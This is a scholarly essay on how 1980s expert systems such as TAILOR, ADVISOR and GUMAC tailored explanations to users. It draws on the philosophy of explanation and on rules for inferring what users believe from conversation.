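Readers of junior encyclopedias are younger than readers of adult ones, as well as less knowledgeable. Paris's first report on the work, *Description Strategies for Naive and Expert Users*, relied entirely on encyclopedias and textbooks. In it, she justified using young readers as stand-ins for novices by arguing that they had had less time to learn about any given subject. She also found that the junior entries were more vivid and repetitive, and used different vocabulary. For example, the "carbon chamber" in *Collier's* is "a little brass box" in *Britannica Junior*. Writers might choose such language for children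 whatever the children know, and might tell a story about sound waves for the same reason.

The beginners' car manual, which Paris added later, is evidence against this. Its title is *A Woman's Guide to Fixing the Car*, so its intended readers were adults, and it traces processes as the children's books do. But it is only one manual, and she took few examples from it.

Further evidence comes from an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Chemical Technology* on the infrared spectrometer, an instrument that analyses substances with infrared radiation. The entry begins by listing and describing the instrument's three main components, but when it reaches the detector, it switches to describing a process in which radiation warms a junction between two different metals and the difference in temperature drives a current through the wires. The readers' age and reasons for reading are the same throughout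 the entry, so they can't explain the switch. Paris suggests that the writers expected readers to be unfamiliar with this type of detector. That would explain the switch well, but she inferred the writers' expectation from the text itself.

Differences in purpose are harder to rule out. Encyclopedias were chosen partly because people consult them for many reasons and all get the same text, so the writers cannot have fitted an entry to any one reader's goal. But a junior encyclopedia may be meant to teach children how things work, while an adult one is more for looking up facts. The car manuals have the same problem, because a professional with a Chevrolet in pieces needs to identify and fit its parts, while a beginner may want to understand why the car will not start.

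On this evidence, age alone is an unlikely explanation. Knowledge fits all the examples, but a mixture of knowledge and purpose might too, and the sample was not designed to separate the two explanations. Writers' choices also do not establish what helps readers. Paris ran no experiments with readers and acknowledged that only thorough psychological testing could show whether she had matched the strategies to the right people.

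The psychological research she cites makes her account plausible. Lancaster and Kolodner found in 1987 that experts knew more than novices about both the parts of a complex device and how those parts affect one another. Wilson and Anderson had argued the year before that readers can fail to understand a text mainly because its writer assumed knowledge they lack. But this research didn't test whether a novice learns more from a description of a process than from a list of parts.

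### Switching strategy within one description

A user may know all about motors but nothing about lifts. Paris's *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* describes how her program TAILOR handled such users by using both strategies in the same text.

TAILOR's user model is an overlay model that lists which devices in the knowledge base the user knows and which basic concepts, such as electricity, the user understands. Knowing a device means knowing its purpose and how its parts work together to achieve it. The devices came from the knowledge base of RESEARCHER, another Columbia program, which read patent summaries.

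TAILOR uses the parts-based strategy if the user knows the device, the general kind of device it is, or at least half of the parts that matter to how it works. Otherwise, it traces the process. It then chooses again for each part, depending on whether the user knows that part or its general kind. Paris claimed only that the threshold of half produced reasonable descriptions, not that it was the best one.

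In one example, TAILOR describes a telephone to someone who knows about loudspeakers and understands electricity, but does not know about microphones. The two parts that matter to how a telephone works are the transmitter, a kind of microphone, and the receiver, a kind of loudspeaker. Because the user knows one of the two, TAILOR starts by listing the telephone's parts, which are a housing, a transmitter, a curly cord, a line, a receiver and a dialling mechanism.

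TAILOR describes the transmitter next. Neither transmitters nor microphones are in the user model, so it switches to explaining the process. Speech sends sound waves against the diaphragm, the waves make the diaphragm vibrate, and the vibration makes the current vary. TAILOR then switches back and states that the receiver is a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm. It doesn't explain how a receiver turns current into sound because, according to the user model, the user already knows this. The description ends with how the housing, cord and line connect.

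If the user model also lists microphones, TAILOR omits the passage about sound waves and describes the transmitter as a microphone with a small metal diaphragm. If the model lists neither microphones nor loudspeakers, TAILOR begins with the process. In the short version of this description, speaking into the transmitter produces a varying current, which flows through the receiver and reproduces the sound. For a telephone with a pulse dialler, TAILOR could generate eight different descriptions that all start from the parts, without anyone having to define eight classes of user in advance.

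The list of basic concepts controls how much detail TAILOR gives about a process. If the smaller steps depend on a concept the user does not understand, TAILOR leaves them out, then asks whether the user would like to see them anyway.

TAILOR generated one description of a microphone for someone who does not know how microphones work and another for someone who does. The first traces the process from the sound waves through the diaphragm and the carbon granules to the changing current. The second omits this process but adds that the diaphragm is clamped at its edges and that a separate system, consisting of a cavity and a button, broadens the response. Each description contains details that the other lacks, so adjusting a single level of detail, as in Wallis and Shortliffe's method, could not produce both.

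Paris argued that combining the strategies takes little extra work, because a program that generates text has to follow some strategy anyway, and these two are about equally complex. She deliberately had TAILOR assume that everyone who asked about a device wanted to understand how it worked, although someone who wanted to buy or repair a telephone would need different information.

### Different reasons for different goals

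McKeown's own system, ADVISOR, concentrated on what the user was trying to achieve. It answered computer science students' questions about which courses they could or should take. McKeown, Wish and Matthews, in *Tailoring Explanations for the User* (1985), give the example of a student who asks whether to take discrete mathematics and data structures together this semester. The advice is yes, but the best reason depends on the student's goal:

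- **To complete the requirements:** all later computer science courses require data structures, and students have to take discrete mathematics alongside it.
- **To keep up with the usual rate of progress:** students normally take both in the first semester of their second year.
- **To plan a timetable:** neither course runs in the spring, so it is better to get them out of the way.
- **To learn about artificial intelligence:** taking data structures now makes it possible to take the introductory AI course next semester, and discrete mathematics has to go with it.

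All four reasons can be true at once, so a student who heard them all would have to work out which one mattered. If the student heard only one that didn't matter, they might reasonably ignore the advice.

ADVISOR arranged its facts about courses in several hierarchies, including one for requirements, one for the usual order of courses and one for subjects. A single course could appear in all of them. Once ADVISOR had settled on a goal, it retrieved facts about the course only from the hierarchy that matched. Rules that needed other facts could not succeed, so the rule trace contained only reasons connected with that goal. Wallis and Shortliffe's program selected from an existing chain of reasoning, whereas ADVISOR selected the facts before it began reasoning, so different students got different reasoning.

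In 1985 the program could not yet produce the full explanations, so the four answers were still targets. By 1988 it could, and the facts it chose affected its advice as well as the reasons it gave. McKeown and Weida, in *Highlighting User Related Advice*, compare two third-year students who ask whether to take Artificial Intelligence. Both have the same academic record and have taken the prerequisites.

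One student wants to take courses in the department's normal order. ADVISOR advises this student not to take Artificial Intelligence yet, explaining that the course belongs to the second term of the third year and naming five earlier courses the student has not taken, such as Computability and Software Lab. The other student wants to concentrate on AI. ADVISOR recommends the course to this student because it is an AI course and all the other AI courses require it. Both answers can be right because the timing of the course is flexible, so whether to take it now depends on what the student wants.

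ADVISOR also removed reasoning that would bury the relevant reason. Its rule for recommending a course has four conditions:

1. The student is allowed to take the course.
2. The course advances the student's goal.
3. There is no better use for that place in the student's schedule.
4. The student will still graduate on time.

For the student interested in AI, all four hold, but the explanation mentions only the second. ADVISOR also cut repetition and obvious statements, such as that the second semester of the third year is a semester. McKeown and Weida were dealing with a trace so full that students might not notice the advice took their goals into account, whereas MYCIN's builders had worried about knowledge missing from the trace.

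Weida and McKeown report in *Inferring User-Oriented Advice in ADVISOR* that a graduate class evaluated the program in the spring of 1987, and that almost 40 students consulted it while registering for courses in January 1988. They call the January results encouraging but give no figures. They also do not compare the tailored explanations with ordinary ones, so the trial shows that students could use the program but does not show that tailoring improved its explanations.

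Weida and McKeown also point out that a person's goals, unlike their expertise, may change several times in one conversation. A goal typed in at the start, as the expertise rating was in Wallis and Shortliffe's program, would soon be out of date. ADVISOR therefore worked out the goal from the student's questions. A student might ask whether the natural language course runs next semester, and then who is teaching artificial intelligence. The natural language course could count towards either a concentration on AI or the electives. The second question fits a concentration on AI, so ADVISOR would adopt that as the goal. If the student had asked about operating systems instead, only the goal of completing the electives would have fitted both questions.

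### A user model taken as given

Apart from ADVISOR's model of goals, these systems were given their user models and treated them as correct. Wallis and Shortliffe's users supplied their own ratings. BLAH could leave out what a user knew only if it had a record of that knowledge. TAILOR received its two lists as input, and Paris described working out their contents as a hard problem she had not tackled.

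An error in a user model may produce an explanation that looks right. If TAILOR's list of what the user knew included loudspeakers by mistake, the program would tell the user that a telephone receiver is a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm. That sentence is true and clear, but it does not explain how a receiver works to someone who doesn't know how a loudspeaker works, and the program would have no indication that anything was missing.

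TAILOR could also introduce errors, because after describing a device it added that device to the list of things the user knew. Paris calls this approach naive because it assumes a perfect learner. If a user had not followed the description of a microphone, TAILOR would still record that they knew about microphones. When that user later asked about a telephone, it would leave out how the transmitter works.

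McKeown and colleagues, who designed ADVISOR, took more account of the possibility of error. They distinguished goals that a student had stated from goals that were likely and goals that were only plausible. They wanted the program to tailor its explanation to a stated or likely goal, and to give a neutral explanation otherwise. For example, if a student had asked only whether the natural language course was running, that would not justify recommending Computability as useful preparation for it. In 1985 the program could not yet identify likely goals.

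According to Weida and McKeown, the later version of ADVISOR assumed that students wanted to take courses in the normal order unless it had inferred another plan. If it had missed the second student's interest in AI, it would have advised against the course that all the other AI courses required. The student might still have spotted the error, because ADVISOR began its explanation by stating the goal it had assumed.

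## The 1988 argument that good explanations need a user model

Programs such as TAILOR and ADVISOR showed how a system could use information about the person asking. Kass and Finin set out to show why a system needs it. They thought that AI researchers understood explanation mostly by intuition, and usually treated it as whatever an expert system printed when someone typed "why?". For a firmer account they turned to the philosophy of science. The argument they built on it has six steps:

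1. Explaining is something a speaker does in order to make a hearer understand.
2. A good explanation is one that the speaker can expect to succeed with that hearer.
3. To succeed, an explanation must be relevant and understandable. If it argues for a conclusion, it must also be convincing.
4. Whether it is any of these depends on the hearer's goals, beliefs and knowledge, so the speaker has to make assumptions about them.
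5. If a system's users are alike, its designers can build one set of assumptions into it.
6. If the users differ, the system needs an explicit model of each one to explain well to all of them.

Kass and Finin also argued that a program could build these models from ordinary conversation, and they wrote GUMAC to demonstrate this. That claim is separate from their argument that a system needs a user model.

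### What counts as explaining

The argument's first step comes from Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), which starts from the act of explaining rather than the resulting text. Kass and Finin give two examples of why the act matters. Someone who watches billiards may come to understand Newton's laws of motion, but nobody has explained the laws to them. Someone who reads "Flammable Liquid: No Smoking" may realise that a flame can make the liquid explode, but whoever wrote the sign was only giving a warning.

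In their summary of Achinstein, a speaker explains to a hearer why something is so if three conditions hold:

- **Intention:** the speaker intends the hearer to understand why it is so.
- **Correctness:** the speaker believes that what they say is a correct answer to the question.
- **Instrumentality:** the speaker intends the words themselves to give the hearer this knowledge. Telling a tenant which leaflet to read about damp does not count as explaining the damp.

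All of these conditions can be met even if the hearer misunderstands the explanation or isn't listening. Achinstein relied on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something (an illocutionary act), such as ordering someone to stop, and the effect this has on other people (a perlocutionary act), such as causing them to stop. Achinstein classed explaining as illocutionary, so someone can explain something even if the hearer doesn't understand it.

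Kass and Finin conclude that it is possible to explain something without considering the hearer at all. That goes slightly too far, because a speaker can hardly intend a hearer to understand without at least assuming that they know the language. Their introduction more carefully treats every explanation as resting on some assumptions about what the user knows. These assumptions can, however, be minimal and unstated, so MYCIN's display of a rule counts as explaining even if it helps few people.

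The correctness condition is also weaker than its name suggests, since it requires only belief. A person who sincerely blames condensation for damp that comes from a cracked gutter has still explained the damp, but wrongly. Achinstein made truth a requirement in his definition of understanding. The philosopher Wesley Salmon quotes that definition in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, and it requires the hearer to *know* that some answer is correct. Nobody can know that a false answer is correct, so a tenant who accepts the condensation story has received an explanation but does not understand the damp. Kass and Finin's summary requires the hearer only to *believe* that the answer is correct, which makes it much harder to distinguish a user who understands from one who is merely convinced.

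### Which question the user is asking

A prison priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. "Well," Sutton replied, "that's where the money is." The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

Kass and Finin took this anecdote from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A question's contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. Asked why he *robs* banks, Sutton might answer that he doesn't like to work. Asked why *he* robs them, he might answer that his wife won't.

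Kass and Finin point out that systems that recite their rules keep no record of alternatives, and so cannot justify one course over another. XPLAIN did better because it recorded alternative methods. In the damp example, a tenant who asks why the system advises a fan might mean "instead of treating the wall for rising damp" or "instead of opening a window". The trace can help with the first, since it records that rule 2 failed for lack of salt, but not with the second, since no rule mentions windows.

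However, their account misdescribes contrast classes. In the theory they were using, a contrast class concerns alternatives to the *fact* being explained, but they treat its members as rival answers, so that explaining means choosing one answer from the right class and denying that the others are correct. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative is handing the apple back to Eve, but a poor one if the alternative is eating some other fruit, since any fruit would have satisfied his hunger. A program must therefore identify the alternatives and find a reason that favours the fact over them.

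Kass and Finin also leave out a part of van Fraassen's theory that matters for user modelling. He held that a why-question depends on a contrast class and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company, but helpful if they are rewiring the house and he fears he has caused a short circuit. In both cases the contrast is with the light being off, so a program that had identified only the contrast could still give the wrong answer.

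Van Fraassen argues against giving every reason at once, using N. R. Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and claims that the accident need not have happened if the view had been clear. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and makes the same claim about the brakes. Because each expert keeps fixed what the other varies, van Fraassen denies that the answers combine into a single larger one. An accident report can still list them all, but its readers must then choose among them.

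So an explainer has to know which question it is answering, but this doesn't show that it needs a stored description of the person asking. Van Fraassen points out that people usually leave the contrast class unstated because the context makes it clear. The father and son, for example, both know that they are rewiring the house. A program could consult a record of the conversation, or ask "instead of what?". Kass and Finin claim only that a user model would be useful for identifying the contrast class, which is about as much as the evidence from contrast classes supports.

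### Explaining and justifying

The philosophers were writing about scientific explanation, but expert systems also have to defend advice that may turn out to be wrong. Kass and Finin therefore distinguish explaining from justifying, which on their account is a weaker version of explaining. A speaker who explains something intends the hearer to know why it is so. To justify a claim, the speaker only has to believe that what they say supports the claim and intend the hearer to accept that it does.

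*Resisting Explanation*, a philosophical paper, argues that explanations differ in kind from arguments in the usual sense, which offer premises as reasons to believe a conclusion. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it does not explain why the storm happens.

Expert systems contain many rules like this. In the damp system, rule 2 infers rising damp partly from a band of salt on the wall. The salt is a sign that water has risen from the ground, but it doesn't make the water rise. Even if the rule were completely certain, it wouldn't explain why the water rose. A scale from belief to knowledge doesn't capture this difference between evidence and cause, and different users may want different things from the same trace. A surveyor who doubts the diagnosis needs a reason to believe it, while a tenant who already believes it may want to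 know where the water is coming from.

### What makes an explanation good

Many explanations satisfy Achinstein's conditions, so a program needs a way to choose among them. Kass and Finin propose judging an explanation by its expected effect on the hearer. By this standard, an explanation that was likely to succeed in the circumstances is good even if the hearer was not paying attention.

They complain that Achinstein's own standards for a good explanation, "interesting" and "valuable", are too vague to guide a program. He was more specific than this suggests. According to Salmon, Achinstein held that a particular way of explaining suits an audience if four things are true:

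- The audience does not yet understand the matter in that way.
- Some answer would enable them to.
- They are interested in understanding it in that way.
- It would be valuable for them to do so.

It is also enough that the explainer can reasonably believe all four. This supports Kass and Finin's argument because it makes the quality of an explanation depend on reasonable beliefs about the audience. Kass and Finin described in more detail what those beliefs have to cover.

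A relevant explanation answers the question and also helps with the goal behind it. Kass and Finin's companion survey includes an example from research by James Allen and Raymond Perrault. A traveller at a station information booth says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the attendant replies "Gate 10". Kass and Finin say the attendant assumes that the traveller wants to board or meet the train, looks for an obstacle to that goal, and finds that the traveller does not know where the train is. To do the same, a system needs to know the user's immediate and longer-term goals, their preferences, and their plan, which may need correcting. It also needs this knowledge to decide what to leave out. A generic user model is enough in this example, because the attendant's assumption fits almost everyone who asks about a train at a station.

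An explanation that serves as a justification has to be convincing. How convincing it is depends partly on the soundness of the argument, which has nothing to do with the user. For example, a deductive argument is stronger than an inductive one, and a highly certain inference is better than a doubtful one. It also depends on whether the user accepts the premises and the reasoning, so the system has to know what the user believes and which forms of argument they find acceptable. Kass and Finin suggest that people who accept analogies may be more convinced by an analogy with strong premises than by a deduction from weak ones.

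They divide the remaining criterion, that an explanation be understandable, into five features:

| Feature | What the explanation should do | What the system needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Take a suitable form, such as a causal account, an analogy or a sequence of events | Their level of knowledge |
| Economy | Give no more information, and use no more words, than necessary | Which missing steps they can fill in |
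| Organisation | Group related information, limit detail and make the structure clear | What interests them, and how well they can draw inferences |
| Familiarity | Use terms and concepts they know, and omit steps they know | The terms, concepts and reasoning steps they know |
| Processing requirements | Take little work to comprehend and interpret | How much they can work out for themselves |

These features can conflict. An unfamiliar term needs a definition, which makes the explanation longer. A short, indirect explanation may be easy to read but leave the user to infer what the speaker meant. Kass and Finin therefore treat the user's total effort as a single measure that covers the other features.

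To predict the effort properly, a program would need a model of human learning, memory and mental load, which Kass and Finin admit in their survey "seems a long way off". Cognitive scientists were then studying much simpler problems, such as how people learn to use a four-function calculator. Familiarity was easier to handle because a system could estimate it from an overlay model. It is the only one of the five features that the 1988 paper sets out to illustrate with its own examples of a user model.

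### Convincing and correct explanations

Kass and Finin recommend that a system argue from facts the user already believes. This is harmless if those facts are true and are the system's actual reasons for its advice. Otherwise, it may make the argument more convincing but a worse explanation of the advice.

Suppose the tenant distrusts humidity readings but is sure that stale air makes walls damp. The damp system could recommend a fan on the grounds that it will remove the stale air. The tenant would probably be convinced and fit the fan, which is the right fix if the problem is condensation. But the tenant would still not know that the water comes from showers and cooking, and might switch the fan off during a shower because the air smelled fresh.

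The conditions for justifying only partly protect against this. The speaker must believe that the statement supports the claim, and soundness is one factor in how convincing an argument is. But Kass and Finin do not rank soundness above acceptance, and their remark about analogies allows acceptance to take priority.

The three criteria for a good explanation also do not require a justification to match the reasoning that led to the advice. Researchers now call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. An argument can have true premises and sound reasoning and still be unfaithful if the system reached its conclusion in some other way. Davis, by contrast, put accuracy ahead of comprehensibility when he designed MYCIN's explanation facility.

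Van Fraassen's theory has a related weakness, which Salmon and Philip Kitcher identified in 1987. Salmon illustrates it by asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. An astrologer answers by describing the positions of the planets when Kennedy was born. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the fact over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. The planets' positions are a matter of record, and to someone who believes in astrology they make that date much more likely than any other, so the answer gets the highest rating. Salmon argues that the formal theory cannot exclude the influence of the stars because it places no restriction on what can count as a relevance relation.

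Outside the formal theory, van Fraassen does restrict explanations to scientifically relevant factors, and the context then selects among them. Salmon did not think this repaired the theory, because it leaves open which relations are scientifically relevant. The restriction does work well as a rule for designing expert systems, though. The knowledge base determines which reasons are available, and the user model affects only which of them the system gives and how it words them. ADVISOR came close to this when it chose between several true reasons for taking the same course. The rule would stop a system from using a user's false beliefs as premises. To keep the explanation faithful as well, the designer would have to limit the choice to reasons in the rule trace.

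Some philosophers would find this too strict. In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk argues that a proper explanation puts its audience in a position to understand, and can do so even if it is false. His example is a video series in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from children to other experts. For the children, they simplify and sometimes say things they believe are false. Gaszczyk holds that the children still gain some genuine understanding.

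This defence of simplification is reasonable, but it does not justify every convenient falsehood. A teacher chooses a simplification because it leads towards a better account of the subject. If a system chooses a premise only because the user already believes it, there is no such reason to expect the user to end up closer to the truth. People also act on an expert system's advice, and a tenant with the wrong idea about the fan may use it badly.

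### From assumptions to a stored model

Kass and Finin conclude that designers can make a system explain well without an explicit user model if the expected users have similar beliefs and intentions. But if users vary in their goals and their knowledge of the subject, as they do in tutoring or investment advice, individual models become "important, even necessary".

The word "necessary" is hard to justify, even by their own example. They imagine a knowledgeable user and a novice who receive the same investment advice. An explanation written for the knowledgeable user would confuse the novice because it would use unfamiliar terms and omit steps. But they concede that the knowledgeable user would probably understand an explanation written for the novice, though its length might lead that user to skip some or all of it. A system that gave everyone the novice's version would therefore waste some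 people's time without confusing anyone. That may be acceptable, especially if headings make the text easy to skim.

This reply works only when users differ in how much they know, not when they want different things, as ADVISOR's students did when they asked about the same course for different reasons. A student would not learn that a course leads to the rest of AI from any amount of extra detail about the department's normal order of courses. Differences in goals are therefore a stronger argument for tailoring than differences in expertise, although most of Kass and Finin's example is about expertise.

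Users can differ without each needing an individual model. If they fall into a few clear groups, a stereotype for each group might be enough. Kass and Finin object to stereotypes mainly on practical grounds, because writing them is tedious and error-prone and could take longer than building the knowledge base. Even they would start a practical system with a generic model and refine it.

An explainer also does not have to make all its assumptions before it answers. It could give a short answer and let the user ask for more, or ask whether the user knows what a dew point is. Kass and Finin themselves thought the novice's explanation would work best in pieces, with the system checking after each piece that the user had understood. Such a system can start out knowing very little about the user and find out what it needs as it goes.

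It would still have to remember some of the answers, or it would define "dew point" every time the term came up. But Kass and Finin mean much more by an explicit model than a few remembered answers. In their survey, they expect such a model to support inferences, describe classes of people as well as individuals, and serve several purposes, such as supporting a dialogue and classifying a new user.

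The argument from good explanations shows that a system with varied users has to respond to differences between them, but not that it has to store a user model. Experiments are needed to test whether a stored model gives better results than asking users questions, offering them choices or letting them follow up.

The survey also points out that someone may consult an advisory system on another person's behalf, in which case the system may need a model of each. If a letting agent asks the damp system about a tenant's wall, the system has to give an explanation the agent can understand and advice that suits the tenant, who will live with the fan.

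### The missing measure of quality

Kass and Finin end their paper with a list of work that still needs doing. One "very important need" is a measure of the quality of explanations, because there was no objective way to determine which of two explanations was better. There was no ready-made measure in philosophy either. Van Fraassen had offered his three tests of an answer with "rather less confidence" than the rest of his theory.

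This is a serious admission in a paper whose thesis is that user models make explanations better, although the reasons for it are plausible and it does not make the thesis false. Without a measure, Kass and Finin could not show that a tailored explanation was better than a well-written general one, or by how much. They also could not weigh the improvement against the work of building the model or the harm done when the model is wrong. GUMAC did not generate explanations, so the tailored explanations in their paper only illustrate what a system could produce.

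Their discussion of relevance includes the beginnings of a test. They suggest that one explanation is better than another if it helps the user finish a task more quickly or with less effort. An experimenter could apply this without a universal measure of quality, by giving tailored explanations to some people and a standard explanation to others, then comparing how many chose the right remedy for a damp wall and how long they took.

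If the experiment measured only how readily people accepted the advice, a system that persuaded them to fit a fan under a leaking gutter would score well. To detect this, the experiment would have to include cases where the system's advice was wrong and record whether the explanation helped people notice.

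## Building a user model from the conversation: GUMAC, 1987–1991

Paris had left aside the question of how a system obtains a user model, and Wallis and Shortliffe had asked users to rate themselves. Kass and Finin conceded that their case for user models would be "merely an academic exercise" if nobody could obtain the models in practice. Their solution was GUMAC, the General User Model Acquisition Component, a program that inferred what users believed from the conversation they were already having with an expert system.

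### Stereotypes and direct questions

Designers already had two ways to fill a user model, and the more common was to write stereotypes in advance. In GRUNDY, Elaine Rich's book-recommending program, each stereotype had one or more triggers. When a user mentioned one, GRUNDY applied the whole stereotype, so a few words of self-description produced many assumptions about the user. David Chin's KNOME used stereotypes in the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered questions about UNIX. It classed users as novice, beginner, intermediate or expert, and sorted facts about UNIX by difficulty.

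In his dissertation proposal, *Implicit Acquisition of User Models in Cooperative Advisory Systems*, Kass (1987) gave an example of how such levels can mislead. A new UNIX user might become curious about pipes, which pass the output of one command to another, and learn a lot about them. KNOME's levels would then suggest an intermediate or an expert, although the user was still a beginner at everything else.

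Kass also pointed out that a stereotype doesn't properly justify any single entry in the model. The entry is there because the user once mentioned a trigger, which may have nothing to do with that entry. This matters when two stereotypes contradict each other and the system has to drop one of the entries. Rich dealt with such conflicts by weighing evidence, but Kass counted five places where a designer might have to supply a weight, from the trigger to each assumption in the stereotype. A designer who moved to a new subject would also have to start again, since stereotypes of UNIX users don't help in giving advice about savings.

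The other way was to ask users directly what they knew about the subject, as Derek Sleeman's UMFE (1985) did. Kass and Finin thought that this took too long and that people are often wrong about what they know. A tenant might claim to know what the dew point is after hearing the term in weather forecasts. Kass cites John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who built tutoring programs and found that students who know little about a subject don't know enough to answer such questions correctly. A program can ask indirect questions instead, but it soon needs too many.

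### Rules from a radio phone-in

Human advisers manage without questionnaires, so Kass studied one, the radio host Harry Gross. Martha Pollack and Julia Hirschberg had recorded and transcribed a week of his phone-in show, *Harry Gross: Speaking about Your Money*, on the Philadelphia station WCAU in February 1982, covering about 100 calls. Most callers had never spoken to Gross before, and their knowledge of investing ranged from almost nothing to a lot. Because Gross and his callers could not see each other, the transcripts preserved most of the information that passed between them.

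Kass drew 18 rules from these calls. *Rules for the Implicit Acquisition of Knowledge About the User* (Kass and Finin, 1987) presents eight of them. None of the rules refers to money, so in principle they could work just as well in a system that advises on another subject, such as damp walls. Gross also used stereotypes, such as "widows" and "senior citizens". Kass accepted that these made Gross quicker, but argued that the 18 rules could account for most of the information Gross used about his callers.

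Several of the rules rely on an account of conversation that the philosopher H. P. Grice published in 1975. Grice held that people normally cooperate when they talk, and described this cooperation in four groups of maxims for speakers. Kass restated the maxims from the listener's side. If users follow them, a system can infer what users believe from what they say.

| Maxim | What a cooperative speaker does | What the system can assume the user believes |
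|---|---|---|
| Quality | Says only what they believe and have evidence for | The statement is true |
| Relation | Says only what is relevant | The statement helps with the current goal |
| Quantity | Gives as much information as necessary, and no more | The statement is enough for the current goal |
| Manner | Is clear, brief and orderly | The statement is clear and unambiguous |

The current goal is usually obvious in an advisory session because the system has just asked a question, whereas in ordinary conversation it can be hard to identify.

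### What GUMAC infers from a statement

In the formulas below, U is the user, S is the system, and bel(U, X) means that the user believes X. The direct statement rule applies the maxim of quality:

coop-agent(U) ∧ tell(U, S, P) → bel(U, P)

GUMAC infers that a cooperative user believes what they tell it. It also breaks each statement into smaller beliefs. Suppose a user mentions having a $10,000 treasury bill (a short-term loan to the US government) at 7½% interest. GUMAC records that the user has heard of treasury bills, interest rates and face values, and knows that a treasury bill has an interest rate. It does not assume that the user knows anything else about treasury bills.

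The relevancy rule applies the maxim of relation:

coop-agent(U) ∧ tell(U, S, P) ∧ current-goal(S, G) → bel(U, subgoal(tell(U, S, P), G))

If a cooperative user tells the system P while it is pursuing goal G, GUMAC infers that the user believes giving P is a step towards G. This rule can therefore capture a user's mistaken belief. For example, if the system is trying to establish the user's yearly income and the user says how much property tax they pay, GUMAC concludes that the user thinks property tax is needed to work out income, although the system's own knowledge base has no such link.

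An ordinary overlay model cannot represent such a belief. GUMAC can represent a user who connects things differently from the system, but those things must be in the knowledge base. For example, it could record a tenant's mistaken belief that a band of salt is a sign of condensation, but it could record the belief that fresh paint seals out damp only if the knowledge base included paint.

The other rules extend the model without any new statement from the user. In these rules, isa(A, B) means that A is a kind of B, and role(A, R) means that A has the property R.

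**Inheritance:** bel(U, isa(A, B)) ∧ bel(U, role(B, R)) → bel(U, role(A, R))

If the user believes that A is a kind of B and that B has a property, the user believes that A has it too. For example, someone who knows that stock has a par value (a nominal value set by the company) and that an IBM share is stock will expect the IBM share to have one.

**Transitivity of concepts:** bel(U, isa(A, B)) ∧ bel(U, isa(B, C)) → bel(U, isa(A, C))

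**Transitivity of goals:** bel(U, subgoal(G1, G2)) ∧ bel(U, subgoal(G2, G3)) → bel(U, subgoal(G1, G3))

These let GUMAC assume that users can join two links into a chain. If a user believes that treasury bonds are government securities and that government securities are debt securities, GUMAC assumes that the user also believes that treasury bonds are debt securities. It makes the same kind of assumption about steps towards a goal.

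**Concept generalisation:** bel(U, concept(A)) ∧ bel(U, concept(B)) ∧ bel(U, concept(C)) ∧ bel(S, concept(D)) ∧ bel(S, isa(A, D)) ∧ bel(S, isa(B, D)) ∧ bel(S, isa(C, D)) → bel(U, concept(D)) ∧ bel(U, isa(A, D)) ∧ bel(U, isa(B, D)) ∧ bel(U, isa(C, D))

Another of GUMAC's rules is that a user who knows three concepts that the system classes under a fourth also knows the fourth and how the others relate to it. Kass's example is that anyone who knows red, blue, green and yellow probably knows the concept of colour. This inference is bolder than the others because it assumes that users classify things as the system does. Most people have the concept of colour, but many people have both a savings account and a checking account without ever thinking of them as securities.

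### What silence can mean

The sufficiency rule applies the maxim of quantity to things the user leaves out. If the system knows that the user must do something to achieve the current goal, such as supply a figure, and the user does not do it, Kass and Finin give four possible reasons:

1. The user is unaware of the current goal.
2. The user sees no connection between the action and the goal.
3. The user thinks the system can manage without it.
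4. The user feels unable to do it.

One of Gross's callers had $2,250 to invest and wanted to know whether to choose a fixed or a variable rate. When Gross asked whether he had any other money invested, the caller said only that he did. Gross had to ask more questions to find out that he had $5,000 in a money market fund and three stocks. The caller plainly knew what he owned, so Kass and Finin concluded that he had not realised these details were relevant.

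They rejected a stronger version of the rule, in which silence would always mean that the user did not see a fact's relevance. That version assumed that a fully cooperative user who knew that a due date mattered, but could not remember it, would say so. Their objection was that people are reluctant to show ignorance and may keep quiet about something they know to be relevant.

The rule therefore only narrows the possible reasons for a silence, and GUMAC needs other evidence, some of it from the dialogue, to choose among them. Under another rule, GUMAC assumes that the user knows the goal behind any question the system asks, which eliminates the first reason. If the user supplies the figure as soon as the system asks for it, the fourth reason is unlikely.

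### Two investors with the same finances

Kass and Finin illustrated the rules with two users of an investment adviser. Each has $10,000 in a savings account and wants to know how to invest it. Their finances are identical, and the system advises both to buy growth stocks. To reach this advice, it works out how much risk the user can accept, how much income the investment must produce and how easily the user must be able to turn it into cash. It then chooses a type of investment.

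The first user is knowledgeable and answers each question fully:

| What he tells the system | Rule that fires | What GUMAC adds to the model |
|---|---|---|
| He has a certificate of deposit (a fixed-term bank deposit), a treasury bill, AT&T shares, and savings and checking accounts | Direct statement | He knows of these investments and of interest rates |
| The same answer | Concept generalisation | He knows of bank securities, which include the certificate and both accounts |
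| He earns $35,000, his wife earns $15,000, and their investments bring in $5,000 | Relevancy | He believes that a spouse's income and investment income count towards yearly income |
| He pays $300 on a car loan and $900 on a home loan, and has no dependents | Relevancy | He believes that loans and dependents affect his financial obligations |

GUMAC then applies a rule for goals that resembles concept generalisation. If the user knows all the steps of a plan that he has to carry out himself, he knows the plan's goal. GUMAC infers that this user understands how the system works out his income and obligations, and in turn how it works out the risk he can accept and the income he needs.

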